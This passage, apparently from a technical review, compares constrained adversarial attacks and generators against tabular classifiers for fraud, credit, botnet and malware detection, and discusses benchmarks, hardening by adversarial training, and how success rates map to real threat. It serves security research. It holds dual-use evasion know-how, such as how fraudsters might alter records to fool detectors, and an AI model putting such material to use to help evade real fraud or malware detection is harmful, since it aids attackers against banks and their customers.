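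| VIME, URL | 6 | 62 | 59 | 55 | 34 |
| VIME, WiDS | 19 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 16 |
| VIME, Heloc | 26 | 31 | 30 | 99 | 77 |
| VIME, FSP | 37 | 36 | 36 | 74 | 50 |
| TabTransformer, URL | 9 | 85 | 59 | 85 | 60 |
| TabTransformer, WiDS | 22 | 61 | 53 | 64 | 22 |
| TabTransformer, Heloc | 28 | 27 | 38 | 100 | 95 |
| TabTransformer, FSP | 35 | 45 | 46 | 74 | 54 |

MOEVA is best or tied for best in 9 of the 12 tests. The best WGAN version comes second in all six tests on Heloc and FSP, where CPGD and CAPGD raise the error by at most 11 points. On URL and WiDS, the best WGAN version comes last in five of the six tests.

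The WGAN column has an advantage over the others because it shows the best result from the three versions in each test. On Heloc, for instance, the 93% comes from the P- version and the 95% from the C- version. A tester who had to choose one version beforehand would have done worse in some tests.

For a single robustness test, these results favour MOEVA, though a generator might still succeed on some records where MOEVA fails. Against VIME on FSP, MOEVA succeeds on 74% of the records and WGAN on 50%, so together they could succeed on 74% to 100%. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report the combined figure, but a tester who has run both attacks can compute it by counting the records on which either attack succeeds.

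### Why the same attack gets different scores

The gradient attacks rank very differently in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. The table shows the RLN network's robust accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Running times are in brackets where the paper gives them.

| Dataset | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 (1 s) | 23.6 (74 s) | 10.8 (19 s) |
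| LCLD (loans) | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 (1 s) | 0.8 (50 s) | 0.0 (10 s) |
| CTU (botnet traffic) | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 (9 s) | 94.0 (98 s) | 94.0 (112 s) |
| WiDS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 (3 s) | 67.7 (52 s) | 60.9 (49 s) |

CPGD hardly affects RLN on URL here, but in the other study it was the strongest attack on the same model and dataset, with a success rate of 94%. Both studies used an L2 budget of 0.5. They differed in their rule lists and in which records they attacked, but neither difference seems likely to explain such a large gap.

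The number of steps might. CPGD's step length at step $k$ of $K$ is

$$\epsilon\times10^{-(1+\lfloor k/\lfloor K/7\rfloor\rfloor)},$$

where $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down. With ten steps, each step is a tenth as long as the one before: 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005 and so on. If the attack scales each step to this length, it can travel a total of only 0.056, about a ninth of the budget. With 100 steps, the first 14 alone can cover 0.7. Related experiments by the same group ran CAPGD for ten steps, and if CPGD had the same limit, it never had a chance to use its budget. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't state how many steps they allowed, so this remains a guess, but it shows why the number of steps belongs in any report.

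The botnet data show more clearly that search effort affects measured robustness. With 100 rounds of search, RLN still labelled 94.0% of the attacked records correctly, so a tester who stopped there would have called it robust. Its accuracy fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. Raising the perturbation budget had little effect.

A success rate is therefore only a lower bound on how many records are vulnerable. The tester should increase the search effort until the rate stops rising, though a better attack might still succeed on more records. TabTransformer stayed robust on the botnet data after 1,000 rounds, which is stronger evidence of robustness than its result after 100 rounds, but not proof.

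### Training time and search time

The case for a generator rests on speed. Dyrmishi and colleagues report the following times for WGAN:

| Dataset | Training, no layer | Training with the layer | Sampling, no layer | Sampling with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 2.3 min | 5.3 min | 0.02 s | 0.03 s |
| WiDS | 5.2 min | 24.5 min | 0.10 s | 0.16 s |
| Heloc | 3.9 min | 6.5 min | under 0.01 s | under 0.01 s |
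| FSP | 1.2 min | 2.3 min | under 0.01 s | 0.01 s |

The thesis attributes the slower training (up to 4.7 times, on WiDS) mainly to converting records to their original units before each repair and back afterwards. This would explain why TableGAN, which has the simplest conversion, hardly slows down. During sampling, the layer adds at most 0.12 seconds for any generator. Sampling from a trained generator can still be slow, since CTGAN and TVAE take about 29 seconds to produce their WiDS records with or without the layer.

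Dyrmishi and colleagues give no running times for CPGD, CAPGD or MOEVA, so the most important speed comparison, between these attacks and the generative ones, is missing. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, CAPGD takes 1 to 9 seconds per test and MOEVA takes 48 to 165 seconds. On URL, MOEVA takes 74 seconds against RLN, about half the time needed to train a plain WGAN attack and a quarter of the time needed to train one with the layer. These ratios are rough because the two studies used different computers and attacked different selections of records, but they suggest that search may well be faster than training a generator for a single pass over a test set.

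The generator becomes worthwhile when the tester needs many more records. If training takes $T$ seconds, and each record takes $g$ seconds with the generator and $s$ seconds with search, the generator is faster overall once the number of records exceeds

$$\frac{T}{s-g}.$$

The $T$ used to find the break-even point should include the time spent choosing settings. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried loss weights from 1 to 100 and four learning rates, separately for the plain and C- versions. If someone trains 20 generators to find a good one, the break-even point is 20 times higher than one calculated from the published training times. It rises again whenever the classifier changes and the generator needs retraining.

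*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that adding constraints also took little extra time for two attacks that only query the classifier, BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJumpAttack. HopSkipJumpAttack produced about four times as many adversarial examples as BoundaryAttack, but at a larger median distance from the originals. Without a common budget, the number of successes doesn't show which attack is stronger.

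### TabularBench

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models on five datasets: loans, web addresses, botnet traffic, malware and survival in intensive care. The intensive care dataset shares the name WiDS with the diabetes dataset used by Dyrmishi and colleagues, but it has a different prediction task and more columns, so the scores aren't comparable.

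Clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. On the web addresses, five types of network with standard training had clean accuracies between 92.5% and 94.4%, but under attack TabTransformer's accuracy fell to 8.9%, while that of STG, another network for tables, fell only to 58.0%. Attacks that ignored the rules were also a poor guide, since Simonetto and colleagues found no relation, for models with standard training, between robustness to those attacks and robustness to attacks that respected the rules.

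On the malware data, every model was almost completely robust without any defence. But the dataset has 24,222 columns, and the benchmark limits the search to 100 rounds, which was too few for some networks on the botnet data. The high robustness may be due as much to the limited search as to the models.

The benchmark measures accuracy only on the critical class, such as phishing addresses, so a classifier that flagged everything would have a robust accuracy of 100%. Of the models tested on the web addresses without extra synthetic data, a version of the network TabNet trained on adversarial examples has the highest robust accuracy, at 91.8%. But its precision, given in the appendix, is only 62.6%, so more than a third of the addresses it flags are legitimate. Since half of the test set is legitimate, this implies that the network flags about 59% of all the legitimate addresses.

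### FraudBench

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) kept the classifier, the budget and the basic attack the same and varied only how the test handled the rules. It used CAPGD's search throughout and enforced no rules in the first setting. The table gives the average number of valid records whose predicted label changed.

| Handling of the rules | LCLD (loans) | IEEE-CIS (online payments) | Sparkov (simulated card payments) |
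|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Repair the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair, and freeze columns the attacker can't change | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, the repair recomputes the monthly instalment from the loan amount, the interest rate and the term. Someone who discarded invalid records instead of repairing them would have found about four successful attacks and might have concluded that the model was safe.

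On the loan data, freezing columns raises the number of valid records with changed predictions, even though it gives the attacker fewer options. With repair alone, 73.2% of the changed predictions belong to valid records, so there are about $2071/0.732\approx2{,}829$ changed predictions in total. Freezing leaves this total almost unchanged but makes all of those records valid. On the online payments, the same calculation gives about 198 changed predictions before freezing and 4.3 after it, because the classifier there relies mostly on columns that the attacker can't change.

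On the two payment datasets, the repair sets the largest value in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0. The budget allows each column to change by at most 0.1, so the 1 can't fall below 0.9 and no 0 can rise above 0.1. The repair always restores the original category, so these tests only cover attacks on the numerical columns. An attacker who can choose another category might do better.

Zeng and colleagues also report that the ranking of classifiers depends on the protocol. They compare models by PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall and suits data with few frauds. On the online payments data, a plain neural network ranks first under a rule-blind attack, and the tree-based model XGBoost ranks first once they filter out invalid records. The neural network scores 0.433 without an attack and 0.432 after filtering, so the filtered test mostly measures ordinary performance, and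 its ranking is probably weak evidence of robustness. FraudBench didn't include MOEVA, CAA or trained generators.

### What to report

The table lists the information needed to interpret a success rate and gives it for one prominent result, the P- version of WGAN against TorchRLN on Heloc.

| Item | Published result |
|---|---|
| Records attacked | All test records, including those already misclassified |
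| Definition of success | Valid and within the budget; "changed prediction" in the paper, "wrong label" in the thesis |
| Clean error rate | 28% |
| Success rate and spread | 93%, with a standard deviation of 4 points over five runs |
| Share of correctly labelled records fooled | Not reported; at least 90% by the formula above |
| Budget | L2 distance of 0.5, also printed as 0.05; the scale of the columns isn't stated |
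| Rules in the search and in the final check | Seven linear rules, which the layer enforces only at sampling |
| Violation rate before repair | Not reported; at least 62% |
| Share of records over the budget | Not reported |
| Access and attempts | Classifier's gradients during training; one attempt per record |
| Time | 3.9 minutes of training and under 0.01 seconds of sampling; time for choosing settings not reported |
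| Strongest rival on the same data | MOEVA, 99%; combined success rate not reported |
| Classifier's false alarms | Not reported |

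## Hardening a model with valid and invalid attacks

A tester who has found successful attacks can use them to improve the classifier. In the bank example, the tester would add (57, 48, 42) to the training data with its true label, "fraudulent", and retrain the classifier. Researchers call this hardening and usually measure the result by the classifier's robust accuracy.

Hardening a classifier takes many adversarial examples, and realistic ones require a lot of computation to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on invalid examples, which are easier to generate, also protects a classifier against attacks that someone could carry out. They studied botnet traffic, text and malware, and the result was different for each.

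### Three ways to train on attacks

Adversarial training produces new attacks throughout the training process, so that they keep up with the changing classifier. It solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the set of permitted changes and $L$ for the classifier's error. The inner maximum finds the most damaging permitted change to each record. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered records.

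The set $S$ can include the rules of the domain. If $S$ limits only the size of a change, the most damaging change may be one that the domain's rules forbid. A defender who wants valid examples has to restrict $S$ further, which means running a constrained attack at every training step. Even with a fast attack, adversarial training needs about 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training.

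Adversarial retraining is simpler. The defender attacks the training data once, adds the resulting examples to the original records and retrains the classifier. This also works for models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with ordinary training and finishes with several passes over adversarial examples only.

### What a realistic example costs

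Dyrmishi and colleagues report the average time that each attack needs to produce one example:

| Case | Attack | Seconds per example | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug (swaps characters) | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS (swaps synonyms) | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler (swaps synonyms) | 0.70 | 4.7 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet | FENCE | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD | 0.002 | 1 |
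| Malware | MOEVA | 36 | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED (alters the program file) | 45.3 | 22,650 |

They count PWWS, TextFooler, FENCE and AIMED as realistic. At these speeds, generating the 1,500 examples they used to harden the malware detector would take 3 seconds with PGD, 15 hours with MOEVA and 19 hours with AIMED. MOEVA's examples meet the written rules but may not correspond to working programs.

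The realistic attacks also take more work. PGD comes with standard software libraries, while MOEVA needs someone to write down the rules. AIMED has to run each altered program in an isolated environment to check that it still works.

### Botnet traffic: invalid examples were enough

For the botnet case, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a neural network on each of three botnets. They hardened each network by adversarial training, once with PGD and once with FENCE, which recomputes dependent columns. None of the PGD examples met the written rules, while all the FENCE examples did. They finally tested every network against FENCE, using 100 steps instead of the 5 used in training.

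| Botnet | Robust accuracy: no hardening | After PGD | After FENCE | AUC: no hardening | After PGD | After FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 78.8% | 71.9% |

(The paper's discussion gives 99.70% for the botnet case, but its table shows 100% throughout.)

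Training on impossible traffic generated with PGD fully protected the networks against FENCE, and it reduced ordinary performance less than training on FENCE examples did. On Virut, training with PGD lowered the AUC by about one point, compared with eight for FENCE.

The evidence is strongest for Neris, because the other two networks already resisted most FENCE attacks before hardening. The Rbot network was also a poor detector before hardening, with an AUC not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Neither robust accuracy, which is measured here only on botnet records, nor AUC shows how many normal records a hardened network flags.

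FENCE is also a single attack that follows gradients. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a long MOEVA search defeated a botnet detector that the gradient attack CAPGD couldn't fool. Full robustness against FENCE may therefore not extend to other kinds of search.

### Text: character swaps gave partial protection

For text, DeepWordBug turned "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", while TextFooler produced "faintly executed comedy". A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.

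Dyrmishi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model DistilBERT with one pass through clean text and four through adversarial text. They then tested both versions against TextFooler and PWWS, two attacks they had not used in training. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Test attack | No hardening | After DeepWordBug | After TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
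| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Tweet Offensive | PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |

Character swaps helped in every test, but synonym swaps always helped more. The table shows a gap of 24.01 points between them against TextFooler on Tweet Offensive. The paper's summary gives the largest gap as 16.94 points, which is the largest only against PWWS.

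PWWS gives a fairer comparison, because a model trained on TextFooler examples has an advantage when TextFooler attacks it. Against PWWS, training on DeepWordBug examples achieved between 36% and 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler examples did. Even the best hardened model got fewer than half of the attacked texts right.

It's also debatable how realistic the synonym swaps are. For her thesis, Dyrmishi later asked 378 people to judge texts, including adversarial ones from nine attacks. They identified 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered and assigned 28.1% to a different class from the original. If a text's meaning has changed enough to change its class, it isn't an adversarial example.

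### Malware: valid examples didn't help

Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained the malware detector, a random forest, with 1,500 examples from each attack in turn, including a version of MOEVA that ignored the rules. They then tested it against AIMED.

| Examples used for hardening | Share that meet the written rules | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
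| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MOEVA without rules | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MOEVA | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The test covered about 1,070 malicious programs, so PGD's gain is roughly six programs. Only the attack that altered real programs made a clear difference.

In the malware case, every MOEVA example met the written rules, but training on them didn't help. In the botnet case, none of the PGD examples met the rules, but training on them gave full protection. Meeting the rules was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for hardening to work in this study. The malware rules describe only part of what makes a program work, which also matters for threat estimates.

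AIMED's 95.24% is probably somewhat inflated, because the same attack generated both the training and test examples. The study had no second realistic attack for malware, as it did for text with PWWS.

### Direction, size and altered columns

Dyrmishi and colleagues propose that invalid examples help when they resemble realistic ones in the direction of the change, its size, and the columns it affects.

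They measure direction by cosine similarity. If one attack changes a record by $\delta_1$ and another changes it by $\delta_2$, this is

$$\cos(\delta_1,\delta_2)=\frac{\delta_1\cdot\delta_2}{\|\delta_1\|_2\,\|\delta_2\|_2}.$$

The cosine similarity of two changes is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The fraudster's realistic attack changes (50, 45, 42) to (57, 48, 42), so $\delta_1=(7,3,0)$. The record (57, 48, 43) is invalid because the old payment of 42 can't disappear, but its change of (7, 3, 1) has a similarity of 0.99 with the realistic one. A classifier that learns to flag this record will probably flag the realistic one too. The impossible record (48, 49, 42) has a change of (−2, 4, 0) and a similarity of −0.06, so training on it gives the classifier little information about the region where the realistic attack lies.

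They measure the size of a change by dividing its length by the distance from the original record to the nearest real record of the class the attacker wants, counting only records that the classifier labels correctly. They call this ratio "aggressiveness". If the nearest legitimate account were 20 euros away, the change to (57, 48, 42) would score $7.6/20=0.38$.

| Data | Attack used for hardening | Cosine similarity with the realistic attack | Its relative size | Relative size of the realistic attack | Protection |
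|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | partial |
| Tweet Offensive | DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | partial |
| Neris | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | full |
| Rbot | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | full |
| Virut | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | full |
| Malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | none |
| Malware | MOEVA | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | none |

The columns that each attack altered are consistent with the same explanation. On Neris, PGD changed every column it was allowed to change, while FENCE changed only a few. Both made their largest change to the same column, a count of bytes sent. In the malware data, MOEVA altered only byte-frequency columns, while AIMED also altered many columns about the functions that a program imports.

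### How well the explanation holds up

The direction and size of the changes separate the malware case from the other two, but they don't explain why protection was full for botnets and only partial for text. The cosine similarities are about the same in both, and the sizes match better for text, where hardening worked less well. On Neris, FENCE's changes were four times as large as PGD's, though Dyrmishi and colleagues call the two similarly aggressive because the absolute difference is only 0.37.

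They also compared the directions of changes in different spaces, using the input columns for botnets and malware and the language model's last hidden layer for text. The model classifies the text directly from that layer, so two attacks that push a text towards the same wrong class may look alike there even if they alter the words very differently.

For text, they add another explanation, that TextFooler's examples spread over a wider area than DeepWordBug's. Their measure of spread is 71.7% higher for TextFooler on positive film reviews, though the difference is only about 6% on non-offensive tweets. The measure also adds up each example's distance from the centre without dividing by the number of examples, so an attack with more successes can score higher without being more spread out.

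AIMED's relative size of 42.26 is also hard to interpret. The thesis gives a standard deviation of 629.34, which suggests that a few extreme files account for most of the average. (The 2022 paper prints this standard deviation in MOEVA's row, apparently by mistake.) A median would better represent a typical file.

The evidence for the explanation is only correlational, and the three cases also differ in the type of classifier and the hardening method. In the botnet case, PGD attacked the network itself throughout training. In the malware case, it attacked a separate neural network, because a random forest has no gradients, and the forest learned from the results only once. Dyrmishi adds in her thesis that the team tried other measures, which gave no meaningful results, and that each case used a single model.

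A better test would keep the data, the classifier and the hardening method fixed and vary only the direction of the invalid examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest something close to this as future work, namely attacks that take little compute and imitate the direction and size of known realistic ones.

### More invalid examples didn't help

Adversarial examples that take little compute to generate would still be useful if a defender could make up for their weakness by training longer or on more of them. To test this, Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the DeepWordBug fine-tuning from 5 passes to 20. Robust accuracy fluctuated but never reached the level that fine-tuning with TextFooler had reached in 5. In the malware case, they increased the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000, and robust accuracy stayed flat for PGD and for both versions of MOEVA.

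They conclude that if invalid examples don't help on a small scale, no number of them will. The flat results support this, but a fourfold increase is small compared with the difference in speed between the attacks. PGD could produce about 34 million examples in the time AIMED needs for 1,500.

### Generators as a source of training data

None of the attacks in the three-case study came from a trained generator. A constrained adversarial generator looks promising for hardening because it produces valid examples quickly, but the malware case suggests that valid examples may not help. Dyrmishi's thesis covers hardening and constrained generators in separate chapters, and the results listed for the generators cover rule compliance, data quality, attack success and running time, but not hardening.

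In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues used ordinary generators to supply extra records. A separate attack then altered a mixture of real and generated records during adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, on the web address data against CAA, an attack that respects the data's rules.

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training | With WGAN records | With TableGAN | With CTGAN | With TVAE | With GOGGLE |
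|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 40.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 54.1 |
| RLN | 10.8 | 56.2 | 54.7 | 55.5 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 66.1 |
| VIME | 49.5 | 69.8 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 73.7 |
| STG | 58.0 | 90.0 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 85.6 |
| TabNet | 11.0 | 91.8 | 89.6 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 66.5 |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. Generated records raised robust accuracy further in only 7 of 25 cases, by at most 9.9 points, and lowered it in the rest. No generator was consistently best across the datasets. Cutmix, which mixes the columns of two real records from the same class, came first in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset.

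Some of the larger gains come with more false alarms. On the loan data, adding CTGAN records raised VIME's robust accuracy after adversarial training from 10.4% to 76.8%. But the published precision and recall imply that the share of loans VIME flagged as likely to fail also rose, from 41% to about 59%, when only 20% failed.

The benchmark's collection includes synthetic data generated with and without the rules enforced, but its result tables have only one entry per generator for each setting. The tables therefore don't show whether repairing the records makes them better for hardening a model.

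### Diff-DDoS: training on attacks from a diffusion model

In *Diff-DDoS*, Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026) used generated attacks to train a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a mobile network. The detector's input is a map of the volume of text messages, calls and internet traffic in each of 81 areas of Milan over ten minutes. It outputs the probability of an attack in each area.

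The researchers first trained the detector on artificial attacks made by multiplying normal traffic by large fixed factors. They then trained the diffusion model TabDDPM on normal traffic and scaled its output mildly to create subtler attacks.

Hardening took three rounds. In each one, they generated 100 attacks, added them to the training data and trained the detector for another 20 passes. During generation, the program repeatedly adjusted the traffic values $x$ by

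$$x\leftarrow x-\lambda\,(p-0.3)\,\nabla p,$$

where $p$ is the detector's average probability of an attack in the attacked areas, $\nabla p$ is its gradient and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. This steers $p$ towards 0.3, below the 0.5 at which the detector raises an alarm. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for the larger of two detectors, ResNet50, and the smaller one, SimpleCNN.

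| Attack | ResNet50: multiplied traffic | ResNet50: diffusion attacks | ResNet50: after hardening | SimpleCNN: diffusion attacks | SimpleCNN: after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 100 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Silent calls | 99.7 | 7.6 | 79.6 | 52.6 | 9.7 |
| Internet traffic | 99.6 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96.6 |
| All three combined | 100 | 0 | 92.8 | 0 | 79.6 |

Hardening helped in most cases, but it made the smaller detector much worse at recognising silent calls. Hussain and colleagues attribute the larger detector's low score on text messages to the alarm threshold. When they lowered it from 0.5 to 0.05, F1 rose from 4.8% to 99.6% on a separate set of attack maps. That set contained no maps of normal traffic, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the lower threshold would cause.

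Attacks that take less compute did about as well as the diffusion method once each method had its own threshold. On silent calls, the diffusion method scored 90.5% and PGD 89.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Both scored 100% on text messages, compared with 47.3% for CTGAN. PGD did this well even though the test attacks came from the same diffusion model as the diffusion method's training examples, which should have given that method an advantage. PGD needs no generator, while TabDDPM took about 22 minutes to train.

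The results also vary widely between experiments with the same guidance settings. In three such experiments, the larger detector scored 9.6%, 7.2% and 100% on text messages, and 100%, 66.8% and 66.8% on internet traffic.

The figure of 66.8% points to a possible flaw in the design. The test set has 168 attack maps and 167 normal ones, and the paper describes a single set of 40 attacked areas. Suppose a detector flagged those 40 areas on every map, whatever the traffic. It would find all $168\times40=6{,}720$ attacked areas and raise $167\times40=6{,}680$ false alarms, for an F1 score of

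$$\frac{2\times6720}{2\times6720+6680}\approx66.8\%.$$

After hardening, the larger detector also scored 66.8% on the old multiplied internet attacks and found all 6,720 attacked areas. It may have learned where the attacks happen instead of what they look like. If so, the high scores may not carry over to attacks in other places.

Hussain and colleagues call an attack "realistic" if it is statistically close to normal traffic, and they didn't check the attacks against written rules. The maps used for hardening had no traffic outside the attacked areas, which would be very unusual in a city. They acknowledge that they had no confirmed real attacks to test against, so the experiment shows only how well the detector resists other synthetic attacks.

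## From attack success to level of threat

The level of threat to a classifier depends on how many people will attack it, how often their attacks will work, and how much harm each success will do. An attack success rate is evidence only of how often attacks work, and only for the attacks tested. Researchers who insist on valid attacks argue that the rest of the estimate is useless if the success rate counts records that cannot exist.

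### The argument for valid attacks

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers can submit only possible records.
2. Unconstrained generators produce many impossible ones.
3. A test that counts impossible records as successes therefore overstates the danger.

Sheatsley and colleagues went further in 2021, arguing that a record that breaks the rules poses no risk because a system that checks for violations can discard it.

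In the bank example, attackers are limited to possible records because the bank's software computes the three columns from real payments. A loan application form is more exposed, since applicants type in their own figures and the form may accept a total debt that doesn't match its parts. Someone with access to the bank's internal systems could also write the impossible record (48, 49, 42) directly into the table. A bank can block impossible records by running the rule checker on every incoming record, but until it does, the test should include them.

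The number of impossible records a generator produces depends on the data. One WGAN attack on the Heloc credit data produced mostly invalid records, while few of the generated web address records broke a rule. The overstatement can therefore be large or negligible.

The conclusion is right about the count of successes, but discarding the impossible records doesn't necessarily give a tester a good estimate.

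### One generator, three success rates

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 fraudulent accounts that the classifier initially labels correctly. The generator outputs one altered record per account, and 800 of them fool the classifier. But 60% of those 800 break a rule, which leaves 320 valid successes, all within the budget.

The tester then adds a repair layer and checks the results again. The 320 valid successes are unchanged, and the repaired records add 380 successes among the other 680 accounts, for a total of 700.

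| Treatment of invalid records | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them | 800 | 80% |
| Discard them | 320 | 32% |
| Repair them | 700 | 70% |

Compared with repairing the invalid records, counting them overstates the attack success rate by 10 percentage points, and discarding them understates it by 38. Many of the invalid records were close to valid ones that also fooled the classifier, so discarding them hid this weakness. Repair had a similar effect on WGAN's attacks on Heloc.

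Even the 80% could have been too low. Some of the 200 records that didn't fool the classifier may be invalid, and repairing them can move them into a region where the classifier makes mistakes. If 150 of them had fooled the classifier after repair, and all 480 invalid records that already fooled it had still done so, the total would have been 950. The success rate from an unconstrained test can therefore be too high or too low, and the tester can't tell which without repairing the records or running a constrained attack.

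### From a valid record to a real account

All 700 records in the example are valid, but the fraudster needs payments that produce them. Pierazzi and colleagues describe this step formally. The attacker applies a series of changes $T$ to a real object $z$, and the attack works if the classifier mislabels $\varphi(T(z))$, the record computed from the altered object. Here $z$ is the account with payments of 50, 43 and 42 euros. The changes must meet four conditions:

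- **Available transformations.** The attacker must be able to make the changes. The fraudster can add payments but can't erase old ones.
- **Preserved meaning.** The altered object must still do what the attacker wants. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues use a set of tests that the original and the altered object must pass alike. For the bank account, a test could check that the stolen money still reaches the same person. A phishing page has to deceive people as well as the detector, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) investigate whether pages that fool the model also fool users.
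- **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to someone who inspects it. The record (50, 49.99, 42) is valid and the fraudster could produce it, but only with at least 1,497 extra payments, which an analyst would probably notice.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The changes must survive any cleaning of the data. Suppose the bank's software drops payments that the sender cancels within a day. A fraudster who adds a payment of 57 euros and then cancels it to save the money is back at (50, 45, 42).

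Real changes also have the side effects described in the first section. Suppose a generator proposes (57, 45, 42), a change of $\delta=(7,0,0)$. If the fraudster adds one payment of 57 euros, the record becomes (57, 48, 42), so the actual change is $\delta+\eta$, where $\eta=(0,3,0)$ is the side effect. The side effect may help the attack or ruin it. A classifier that flags every account with an average above 47 euros would miss the proposed record but flag the actual one. The fraudster could bring the average back to 45 by adding four more payments of 42 euros, but this would change the number of payments, which the classifier may also use.

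The step from valid to realistic can be large, as the malware study in the previous section suggests, but it isn't always an obstacle. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced thousands of altered Android apps that evaded a well-known malware detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. They designed the attack to meet all four conditions and assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector.

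They also prove that a realistic attack can exist only if some valid record fools the classifier, and that the reverse holds if the attacker can make every change the rules permit. That condition is roughly true of images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but it fails in the payment example because no added payment can turn (50, 45, 42) into the valid record (48, 45, 43).

These results limit what a success rate can reveal. Let $V$ be the share of accounts with at least one valid adversarial example at any distance, $R$ the share for which the fraudster can bring one about, and $s$ the measured success rate on valid records. If the rules are correct, then

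$$R\le V\quad\text{and}\quad s\le V.$$

Neither inequality determines whether $s$ or $R$ is larger. With a measured 70%, the realistic share could be 10% if most of the valid records belong to accounts that the fraudster couldn't create. It could also be 90% if the generator missed many realistic attacks.

A tester can narrow this down by drawing a random sample of the successes and trying to build the accounts behind them. Suppose the tester can build 20 out of 50. The estimated share of accounts with a realistic attack from this generator is then $0.70\times0.40=28\%$, with a range of about 18% to 38% from sampling error. The share open to any realistic attack may be higher, because a different attack could succeed on other accounts.

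### Access to the classifier

An adversarial generator needs the target classifier's gradients during training, and outsiders rarely have them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on real network intrusion detectors are impractical for this reason and because the detectors are not designed for outsiders to query. It says the most practical attacks are simple blind changes that require no knowledge of the model, and it uses this point to support its own lightweight defence.

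An attacker without access to a detector can train a substitute model and hope that attacks built on it also fool the detector. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested this by running eight attacks built on one substitute network against fifteen intrusion detectors. The average success rate was 41%, but it fell to 3% against a defence that combined several models and trained them on adversarial examples.

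The 41% needs careful interpretation because Alatawi counts every altered attack record that a detector labels as normal traffic, even if the record is invalid or the detector would have missed the attack without the alteration.

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) enforced rules on network traffic during the attack and still found transfer rates of up to 93% with one algorithm and 100% with another. These are the highest rates, but they suggest that domain rules don't prevent transfer.

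For the bank, the tester could train the generator on a substitute classifier and submit the generated records to the real one. If 700 of 1,000 records fool the substitute and half of those also fool the real classifier, an outsider with one attempt per account succeeds on 35% of accounts.

A white-box result is still useful. Pierazzi and colleagues defend their assumption of complete knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. An employee might leak the model, or an outsider might build a very good substitute. The white-box figure applies in those cases, while the transfer figure applies to an attacker who has only a substitute.

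### Distance and the attacker's cost

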